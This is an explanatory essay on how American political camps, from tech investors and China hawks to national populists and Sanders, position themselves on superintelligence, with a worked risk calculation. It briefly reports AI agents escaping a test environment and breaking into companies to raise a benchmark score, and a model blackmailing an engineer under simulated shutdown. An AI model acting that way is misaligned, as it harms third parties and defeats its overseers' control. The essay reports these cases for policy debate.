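# How political movements on the right and left position themselves on superintelligence

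## What superintelligence means in politics and what positions are possible

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word to general readers in his 2014 book of that title, but for about ten years afterwards the subject was discussed mostly by researchers and the donors and campaigners around them. In 2025 and 2026, legislators, presidents and election campaigns took it up, above all in the United States. Positions on it do not follow party lines. In September 2026, Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a nationalist strategist who once advised Donald Trump, spoke against the AI industry one after the other on the same Washington stage. According to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), they agreed on little about how to regulate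 it.

### The terms

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control of the future away from humans. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. It can lead to an existential catastrophe, but it can also be temporary, for example if engineers manage to switch off an escaped system after three days. An existential catastrophe could also happen without loss of control, for example if someone used a perfectly obedient AI system to design a pathogen.

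Politicians define superintelligence differently, and the differences have legal consequences. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, applies the word to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Because matching human performance is enough, the definition includes what the industry calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI roughly as capable as a person. On September 3, 2026, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). If it does, the definition could cover a product already released. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out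 the disempowerment of humanity, even if it does everything else poorly.

Trump has broadened the word much further. On September 29, 2026, he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era. The law firm Arnold & Porter advised clients in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the new term has, for now, the same legal meaning as the old one. Federal documents written after the order may therefore use "super intelligence" for ordinary software. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could adopt.

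### Issues that travel under the same name

Much of the public argument about AI is about harms that don't require superintelligence. Opponents of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, object to higher electricity bills, and in September 2026 the House of Representatives was preparing to vote on a bill to shield households from those costs. Workers worry that employers will replace them with AI. Parents whose children died by suicide after talking to chatbots attended the assembly where Sanders and Bannon spoke. Congress could address all of these harms and still leave companies free to build a machine that outperforms people at most things.

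The issues overlap, and politicians sometimes link them deliberately. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. In the draft text, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted computer scientists who want a prohibition on superintelligence. The link makes sense because developers need data centres to train stronger models, so building fewer of them would probably slow progress. But voters who support a moratorium because of their electricity bills do not necessarily have a view on superintelligence.

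Election results also need careful interpretation. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups competing over AI policy, reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures went against data centres in November 2026. It also cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure doesn't separate AI from data centres, and it doesn't measure views on superintelligence.

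### How the subject entered politics

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Politicians could now cite a warning from the industry's own leaders. The statement contained no policy, so people who disagreed about every practical step could sign it.

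In 2026, people who warned about superintelligence gained actual incidents to point to. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive and a leading proponent of fast development, said the industry might have to pace itself to give society time to adapt, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported.

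A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for help building tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The full sentence, which the AI training company SmarterX reprinted, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, so the signers had not yet asked for a slowdown itself.

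Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. He had warned in January that superhuman AI could do "civilization-level damage" without quick action, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) paraphrased him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. One reason was that AI had begun to do a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The July incident had also persuaded him that a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments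 then try to reach terms with authoritarian ones.

The essay appeared days after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old employee, left Anthropic, saying that the company was building something that could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026), an article in The American Conservative, reports that Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei. Trump answered on social media that the risk was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Within a week, Republicans and Democrats had to take a position on a proposal from one company's chief executive.

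### The range of positions

The most permissive position is that the United States should build AI as fast as possible and that government should remove obstacles to doing so. The standard example is the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (Wilson Center, 2026) quotes the plan's premise that the country is in a "race to achieve global dominance".

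The next position relies on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, six technology executives signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls and outside auditors but can't be enforced in court, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

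Supporters of mandatory testing want the law to require the same kinds of checks. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its coalition partners asked for government-set safety standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). The coalition ranged from the progressive Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

Requiring government approval before release is stricter than requiring testing, because a company must wait for an official to agree instead of releasing its model once it has met the standards. Humans First, a conservative group, asked Trump in May 2026 to require such approval for every powerful model. SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* notes that officials who favoured testing had not supported approval.

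A pause is a temporary halt to the development of more capable AI, such as the six-month one proposed in the March 2023 letter. A ban prohibits superintelligence itself, and the Sanders–Casar bill is the main American example.

The strictest positions are only roughly in order, because a pause and a ban forbid different things. Under a pause, every leading company stops now, including those nowhere near superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence lets them continue up to a line, provided someone can define that line. Sanders and Casar want both a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in force. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban that looks more like a very long pause, because the ban could end once scientists broadly agree that the work is safe and the public supports it.

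Amodei's "pacing" falls somewhere between mandatory testing and a pause. Companies would keep training models, but more slowly, while outsiders checked that safety work had kept up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Some politicians also change their positions. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight in June 2026, less than two weeks after he had postponed the ceremony for a similar one. By September he was dismissing the danger as a hoax, and two weeks later he presided over an accord on safety controls.

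### Three questions behind the positions

A movement's position on this range depends largely on whether it believes superintelligence is near, what it sees as the main danger, and whom it trusts to control the technology.

A movement that expects superintelligence in fifty years, or never, has little reason to push for a ban. Amodei's views show how much timing can matter. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, so the extra months would have been wasted. By September 2026 he feared that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm, meaning one with aims its makers did not intend, could take over the whole internet. But believing that superintelligence is near can strengthen the case for a race as well as the case for a halt, because arriving second may also look intolerable.

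Positions therefore depend largely on what a movement sees as the main danger, and movements name at least four: the machine, its owners, the state, and a foreign rival. Researchers who worry about loss of control fear the machine. Those whom Gage calls AI populists think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology. Sanders combines the two fears. When his office announced the bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it spoke of stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Technology investors are more inclined to fear the state, because they think regulation protects established companies and helps China. China is the rival in nearly every American version of the argument, but people draw different conclusions about what to do. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN that a moratorium would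 let China overtake the United States. Bannon, who is at least as hostile to Beijing, wants curbs on the companies and wants Chinese nationals out of American laboratories.

The positions also differ on whom to trust with superintelligence. Johnson supports guardrails but would leave companies responsible for policing safety. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September argued that experience shows companies can't be trusted with that job. Trump trusts a president, specifically himself. Sanders complains that the public has had almost no say, and his ban would let nobody have the technology. In June, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause development and that it would help build the means to do so, while OpenAI maintained that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single company or interest group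 should decide the pace. OpenAI's position could be read as deference to voters or as a way of declining to slow down first.

People can support the same policy for different reasons, because a position rests on several beliefs. Humans First and Amodei both want government to be able to keep a dangerous model off the market. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* sets out the conservatives' reasoning: private companies cannot police themselves, some have talked of selling their best systems to countries with different values, and models that could help design bioweapons deserve the scrutiny that government already gives to nuclear material and aircraft. Amodei runs one of those private companies and thinks that careful companies can build AI safely. He wants government to have the power to block models because he expects biological risks and "serious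 AI autonomy risks" to follow soon from models like his own, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June. The two sides could support the same clause in a bill but might disagree over China. Amodei wants export controls together with talks on safety, while Bannon, who signed the Humans First letter, wants curbs on any exchange of knowledge, chips or technology with China.

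## The case for building fast: technology investors and China hawks

People who want the United States to build AI quickly also disagree about why. The investor Marc Andreessen expects enormous benefits and thinks the danger of extinction is imaginary. Another investor, Peter Thiel, takes the danger seriously but is more afraid of what governments might do about it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, suspects the motives of the people raising the alarm, and Speaker Mike Johnson worries mainly about China. All four oppose strict legal limits on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Because they believe different things about superintelligence, evidence against one argument may not weaken the others.

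### Growth and liberty

Andreessen helped write one of the first popular web browsers and now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that societies whose economies stop growing end up fighting over what they already have. He says growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can sustain it because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. Since intelligence produces technology and AI adds to the supply of intelligence, he expects AI to help with almost every problem, including disease. He concludes that slowing AI down would cause deaths that it could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder".

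The manifesto's case for liberty is partly about markets. Andreessen agrees with the economist Friedrich Hayek that no central authority can know enough to direct an economy. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep about 2 percent of the value their technology creates. On that estimate, a regulator who delays a useful product harms the public far more than it harms the investor.

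The other part is about speech. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay his firm (a16z) published in June 2023, Andreessen predicted that AI would become the "control layer for everything in the world". He thought a small coastal elite wanted to decide what AI may say, as he believes it did with social media, and he objected to that elite's demand for "alignment" with human values. Safety researchers generally use the word more narrowly, to mean getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend.

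Andreessen took much of his vocabulary from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that became widely known in 2023. Its supporters believe unrestricted technological progress, especially in AI, will solve problems such as poverty, war and climate change. Some also want to spread consciousness through the universe. They call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. Andreessen put two of the movement's pseudonymous accounts at the top of his list of "patron saints". He also borrowed the philosopher Nick Land's idea of a "techno-capital machine", in which markets and technology keep driving each other forward, though he insisted the machine serves humans.

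The argument assumes that AI can become vastly more capable and remain a tool. In the a16z essay, Andreessen called the fear of AI killing humanity a "category error". He reasoned that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also complained that those who predict catastrophe can't say what evidence would prove them wrong.

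But a system can be dangerous without being alive. If developers train it to reach a goal, it may get around human control when that helps. The OpenAI agents that broke into outside companies in July 2026 were trying to get a better test score. There is also some evidence of the kind Andreessen asked for. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026) mentions an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing a simulated shutdown, tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 percent of runs. That scenario was extreme and artificial. Neither case shows that a superintelligence would kill everyone, but both show that AI systems can work against the people in charge of them without having evolved to survive.

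The claim about murder also depends on how large the danger is. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 60 million avoidable deaths. But if the extra year of safety work lowered the probability of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average, counting only people alive today. Andreessen can ignore this side of the calculation only because he puts the probability of extinction near zero, so his argument from growth depends on the toaster argument being right.

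Some people who share Andreessen's goal disagree with him about speed. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The history of nuclear power could support that view, because the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to turn the public against reactors. Andreessen thinks excessive caution destroyed nuclear power.

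Andreessen's views seem to have changed little. *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a Polish profile of him from Spider's Web, recounts that in May 2026 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI is a kind of alchemy that turns sand into thought. The manifesto had already used that image. In June, he and Malice discussed his view that common fears about technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity (Malice and Andreessen, 2026, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity*). Both conversations took place before the July incident.

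His views matter in Washington. He sits on the president's science council and a Pentagon advisory body, and he is a leading election donor. Spider's Web cites a Bloomberg report that White House officials call his firm first when they consider AI policy. According to the report, a former official thought the firm's chief lobbyist could in practice veto proposals. The White House denies it.

### The fear of a world state

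Thiel co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the figure who in Christian tradition gains power before the end of the world. Recordings of the lectures leaked, and The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private 'Antichrist lectures'* (2025) reports that he described critics of technology and AI as "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

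The insult has a political argument behind it. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, Thiel described the Antichrist as someone who seeks to dominate the world through a single state, with Nero and perhaps Napoleon as forerunners. He told The New York Times that this could happen today because people's default answer to existential risks is "one-world governance", a remark Lonsdale quotes in a sympathetic essay, *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. Applied to AI, the reasoning is that if one country bans a dangerous system, developers can build it in another, so an effective ban must be global, and someone must have the power to enforce it everywhere.

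A would-be tyrant could therefore win support by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising to prevent it. In remarks that Arc quotes, Thiel links this promise to the biblical phrase "peace and safety" and warns that frightened people would not look closely at the terms of the peace. He also thinks that fear of catastrophe pushes societies into stagnation, itself a danger in his view. These views imply resisting global regulators and accepting more risk from new technology. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) stressed how libertarian the lectures were.

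Unlike Andreessen's argument, Thiel's doesn't depend on AI being harmless. He can accept that superintelligence might kill everyone and still think a permanent world tyranny is more likely or worse. Evidence that AI is dangerous might strengthen his case, because it would make people more willing to hand over power.

Thiel had published the argument by July 2026. Fortune (2026) objected that the Antichrist he describes, a well-meaning technocrat who talks about safety and global coordination, looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. The resemblance is a reason to be suspicious of his argument, but it doesn't show that it is wrong.

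Arms control is a better answer to Thiel's fear of a world state. Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors visit chemical factories, and this has not led to a world state. Countries could inspect large data centres in a similar way as long as training the most capable models requires them. Thiel's fear becomes more plausible if developers learn to build superintelligence on ordinary computers, because enforcement would then require much closer surveillance. Nick Bostrom argued in 2019 that such surveillance might be humanity's only protection against some future technologies.

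The race itself is also a problem for Thiel's argument, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence might be able to impose a world state without anyone's consent. Someone who fears a single inescapable power has reason to want limits on the companies and governments that could gain it this way, as well as on the regulators who might stop them.

### Regulatory capture and effective altruism

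Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. In 2023 Andreessen warned of this danger by comparing AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they profited from illegal sales. In his analogy, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are companies seeking protection from competition. He thought the same thing had happened with banking reform after 2008, when Congress set out to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" and those banks ended up bigger.

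David Sacks, a venture capitalist, has made this charge most persistently. He was the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar and now chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. In May 2025 he said that superintelligence escaping human control was a legitimate worry, but that Anthropic had exaggerated it far beyond the evidence and had an agenda. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, reports that by October he was accusing the company of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering".

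Sacks worries about losing control of AI, unlike Andreessen, who compares it to a toaster. Freedom Bunker reproduces a post in which Sacks says his "biggest worry" is that a company might train a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He accuses Anthropic of moving in that direction.

In August 2026 Sacks attacked a plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) lists Altman and Musk among those who praised the plan. Sacks said the new body would answer to government and approve models before release, so calling it self-regulation was a "fig leaf". He compared it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, where Americans queue for driving licences. A start-up may run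 out of money while waiting for approval, whereas a large company can afford the delay.

Another objection to Amodei's proposal that companies agree to limit their speed is that competitors who agree to restrict what they produce may break antitrust law. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes the complaint that companies want an exemption so they can "form a cartel".

Many conservatives extend the charge from companies to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many effective altruists concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best uses of both. In 2023 Andreessen was already calling AI risk a "cult" and pointing to its former donor Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. By September 2026 the Washington Free Beacon's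 *Hey Dario* (2026) could call Amodei "the effective altruist" as an insult.

Dario Amodei wants outside organisations to test and audit AI companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) says that many suitable organisations have links to Anthropic through funding, friendship or marriage, so his associates could control his competitors. Wilcox sees the same network in the press, because Dustin Moskovitz, an early backer of Anthropic, helps fund a centre that places journalists in newsrooms.

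The concern about auditors is reasonable, but Congress could address it by barring evaluators with financial ties to a developer or by having government employees run the tests. Amodei's November proposal allows testing both by government agencies and by organisations they license. A company can also profit from a warning that is true, and investors who profit from fast development have interests too. Andreessen conceded that identifying people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer.

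Anthropic answers the charge of regulatory capture by pointing out that the laws it has supported exempt smaller developers. Whether those exemptions work depends on where legislators set the threshold. In October 2026 Sacks criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A fixed threshold will cover more companies each year as computing gets cheaper, and Sacks warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His criticism is fair, but Congress could address it by raising the threshold as the leading models grow. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks also wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies".

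David Sacks unexpectedly answered Amodei's call for pacing with "go ahead". OpenAI and Anthropic set the frontier, he argued, so they could slow down without a law. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes his post at length. He thought the companies had commercial reasons to slow down, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to lawsuits and customers want predictable products. If they refused to do so until they got the regulations they preferred, he would take that as proof of regulatory capture or an election-season trick. He was blunter on television, saying "If you can't control it, then don't do it", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

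Each company may be willing to slow down only if the others do. An agreement or a law would solve this, but critics call an agreement a cartel, and Sacks calls the proposed laws regulatory capture. Without either, each company would have to slow down alone. Anthropic has done so to a small extent by delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, but a delay of years would be much harder to sustain while competitors kept going.

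Sacks has remained critical of Amodei. When Amodei published his legislative principles on November 30, Sacks answered that the "regulatory capture could not be more obvious". In a National Review post, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) described a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

### The race with China

Johnson argues that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium on AI, with "serious national security implications for every American family" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). He thinks companies can regulate themselves and slow down if they want to. Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, reported his warning against an "emergency moratorium". He would prefer to bring the companies' leaders together with members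 of Congress to work out a balance. He also rejected a transnational AI agency, though he expected Trump and Xi Jinping to "make commitments to one another".

Andreessen had made a similar case in 2023, when he called Chinese dominance of AI the technology's "single greatest risk". He said that China sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread that model abroad (Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He concluded, "We win, they lose" (Guzman, 2023). Sacks likewise told CBS that China would "race ahead" during a pause.

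The AI "race" can mean a contest between countries to build superintelligence first and gain a lasting advantage over all others, or a contest between American and Chinese companies to supply the AI that the rest of the world uses. The introduction to a February 2026 conversation with Andreessen on The a16z Show is mainly about the second. It describes Chinese open-source models as months behind American ones and much cheaper, and predicts that the world will run on one system or the other. A limit on training the strongest models would do little to stop American companies from selling the ones they already have, so the China argument against such a limit is strongest if superintelligence is near and building it first is decisive.

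Even people who believe both don't necessarily want to go as fast as possible. In his November essay, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he still proposed speed limits. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who chairs Humans First, wants to beat China but also wants guardrails, according to the Fox News report *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026).

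Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers the most direct alternative. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland therefore proposes that the United States pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, American companies should resume, but as slowly as they can without losing. The plan depends on two uncertain beliefs, that China might agree and that the United States can safely find out. Sacks thinks Chinese participation is very unlikely.

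### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that racing carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Slowing down reduces this to 3 percent, but if no catastrophe happens, there is a 50 percent chance that a rival builds superintelligence first. Let L be how bad a rival's lead would be, on a scale where a catastrophe counts as 1.

Let L be how bad a rival's lead would be, on a scale where a catastrophe is 1. The expected loss is 0.10 from racing and 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.5 × L from slowing. If a rival's lead is a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, the expected loss from slowing is 0.0785, so slowing is better. If it's three tenths as bad, the expected loss from slowing is 0.1755, so racing is better. The two are equal when L is about 0.14. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about policy because one of them is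 more afraid of Chinese power.

This simple version leaves out at least two important possibilities. A country could race and still lose, and a treaty that each side can verify might keep the rival from building first. The table adds both, again with invented numbers.

| Policy | Expected cost if L = 0.1 | Expected cost if L = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Race, and the rival never builds first | 0.100 | 0.100 |
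| Race, with a 30% chance that the rival builds first anyway | 0.127 | 0.181 |
| Slow down without a treaty | 0.079 | 0.176 |
| Slow down with a verified treaty that cuts the rival's chance to 10% | 0.040 | 0.059 |

A 30 percent chance of losing the race is enough to make slowing down slightly better than racing, even when L is 0.3. A treaty makes slowing down much better if China signs and the inspections work. Under Lifland's plan, the United States can also return to racing if talks fail. But a pause for negotiations uses up some of the American lead, so whether it is worth trying depends on how likely a treaty is.

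The calculation also omits points that favour the hawks. A rival that builds first might lose control of its system, so L should include the risk of an accident in China as well as the harm of Chinese dominance. But an American rush to build might lead China to take more risks. All the probabilities here are made up, and nobody knows the real ones with any confidence.

### Selling chips to China

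Conservatives who agree that the United States must win the AI race disagree about whether to sell China the chips used to train AI. If being first is decisive, the country would seem to have a strong reason not to sell them. But in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had sponsored a bill to make chipmakers serve American buyers first, but Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Bannon wants China to get no American chips.

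Supporters of chip sales to China, including Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have argued that Chinese companies that can buy American chips will remain dependent on American technology, while a ban would give the market to Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei. This argument makes most sense if the race is about whose technology the world uses. Opponents focus on the race to build the strongest system, in which a chip sold to China helps it train its models now, even if the sale also keeps Chinese buyers loyal to Nvidia.

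Anthropic supports restricting chip sales to China, which has drawn the dispute over those sales into the argument about regulatory capture. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Wilcox, writing in the conservative outlet The Blaze, treats the comparison as another exaggerated warning from a company that wants to write rules for its own benefit. He accuses Anthropic of casting suspicion on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they threaten its business of selling access to closed ones. On chips, he attacks Anthropic for a policy that many China hawks support.

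Export controls could also make it safer to slow down. In the first version of the worked example, racing was better when L was 0.3, but slowing would be better if controls cut the rival's chance of building first from 50 percent to less than about 24 percent. This is close to Amodei's reasoning, and it means people who want to hold China back and people who want to slow American companies can support the same chip restrictions.

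### Divisions in September 2026

Amodei's call for pacing split the industry. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) reported that Altman and Musk supported it and that Musk called for a system of peer review. Musk has long feared AI while competing to build it. He signed the March 2023 pause letter and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. His support matters to this camp because its members can't easily dismiss him as an effective altruist or a friend of government regulation. Sceptics can still point out his commercial interest in how fast OpenAI and Anthropic move.

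Huang took Trump's side. When Trump phoned a technology conference and complained that a slowdown would help his opponents and China, Huang told him, "We're not going to let that happen, sir." Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips to companies that train AI, so it would probably lose business if they trained less. Several large AI stocks fell 4 to 8 percent after Amodei's essay, which suggests investors expected a slowdown to hurt those companies. Gene Munster, an investment manager, thought investors had overreacted. He expected a small slowdown, like a car going from 200 miles an hour to 195, because the companies couldn't trust each other enough to do more, and neither could the United States and China.

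Other executives accepted part of the safety case. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said alignment could become the "gating factor" for larger models, meaning that his company might have to solve it before going further. Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, supported independent evaluations but opposed any limits that the leading laboratories negotiated for themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote. His objection does not rule out limits set by Congress, and Sacks's October comment on the draft bill also leaves some room for them, provided that start-ups are exempt.

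## The case against on the right: national populists and religious conservatives

*How AI Is Splitting the Right*, in The American Conservative, divides the American right into three camps. Andreessen and Sacks speak for the smallest, which is rich and well connected. Most elected Republicans belong to a larger, undecided camp that usually sides with business. The third camp is sceptical of AI and draws on the populist and religious parts of the right.

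National populists put nation, workers and sovereignty before markets, and they object to the power AI gives its owners. Religious conservatives object to the idea that a machine could replace a human being. Many people hold both views, but the arguments are separate. Public ownership of AI companies might satisfy a populist, for example, but not someone who thinks building a superhuman machine is idolatry.

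### Technology elites and public control

Steve Bannon ran Trump's 2016 campaign in its final months and now hosts the podcast War Room. In an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, he called AI "the central issue of our time". He cares most about who decides the country's direction, and he thinks that at the moment "the tech bros run the deal".

He fears what he calls "technofeudalism". Americans could come to depend on the few companies that own the AI systems they need for work, study and business, much as medieval peasants depended on the lords who owned the land. Conservatives didn't coin the word. Yanis Varoufakis, a left-wing economist and former Greek finance minister, published a book called *Technofeudalism* in 2023.

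Superintelligence would make this fear much more serious. Ordinary people have some power over the rich because the rich need them as workers and customers, and some power over governments because governments need taxpayers and soldiers. An owner of machines that outperform people at most things would need ordinary people far less. The argument applies even if AI stays under human control. A superintelligence that did exactly what its owner wanted might be the worst case, so research on making AI obedient doesn't address this fear.

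Populists also appeal to experience. Many compare AI to globalisation, which cost American factory towns many jobs. They remember, too, that social media companies suspended Trump's accounts after the riot at the Capitol in January 2021. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) criticised the billionaires who "censored conservatives for years" for now presenting themselves as the stewards of Trump's movement.

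Another populist argument is that the public has already helped build AI. According to F-NEWS's German article *Bannons KI-Aufstand*, Humans First argues that companies built their systems with American data, American energy and decades of publicly funded research, and now expect the public to put up with the consequences. *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* (Conti, 2026) reports that Bannon and Sanders have both endorsed partial nationalisation of the companies.

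Public ownership would give taxpayers a share of the profits and perhaps a say in the companies' decisions, but it wouldn't by itself make the technology safer. A government that owned part of OpenAI would profit from its rapid growth, which could make the government less willing to slow the company down. Populists are also often vague about how they would protect jobs. The American Conservative suggests the subject is uncomfortable for any Republican, presumably because the obvious remedies involve restricting or taxing business.

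Bannon objects to superintelligence itself as well as to its owners. He signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and told Blaze Media that "we are summoning the demon", a phrase Musk had used about AI in 2014. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he spoke of "the bottomless pit abyss of the downside". But he also says "We're not doomers", which is consistent with his warnings if a doomer is someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain. Bannon seems to think that catastrophe is possible and that the government should hold the companies back.

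In 2025 Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, voted for Trump's budget bill and then discovered that it would stop states from regulating AI for ten years. She said she would have opposed the bill had she known, because nobody could tell what AI would be able to do in ten years. That reasoning applies to superintelligence, but her objection was to taking away the states' power to regulate.

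### Human dignity and transhumanism

The religious argument begins with the book of Genesis, in which God creates human beings in his own image. Many Christians conclude that every person, including a newborn baby or someone with dementia, has a worth that doesn't depend on intelligence or usefulness. By this reasoning, a machine that exceeded every human ability wouldn't lower anyone's worth. The worry is that once such machines existed, employers and governments might treat people who were no longer useful as worthless, and people might start to defer to the machines as they once deferred to God. Fortune (2026) reported that many religious Christians already see AI as a kind of "false god".

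Much of this worry concerns transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. Some transhumanists hope to connect their brains to computers or copy their minds into them. The British biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in the 1950s.

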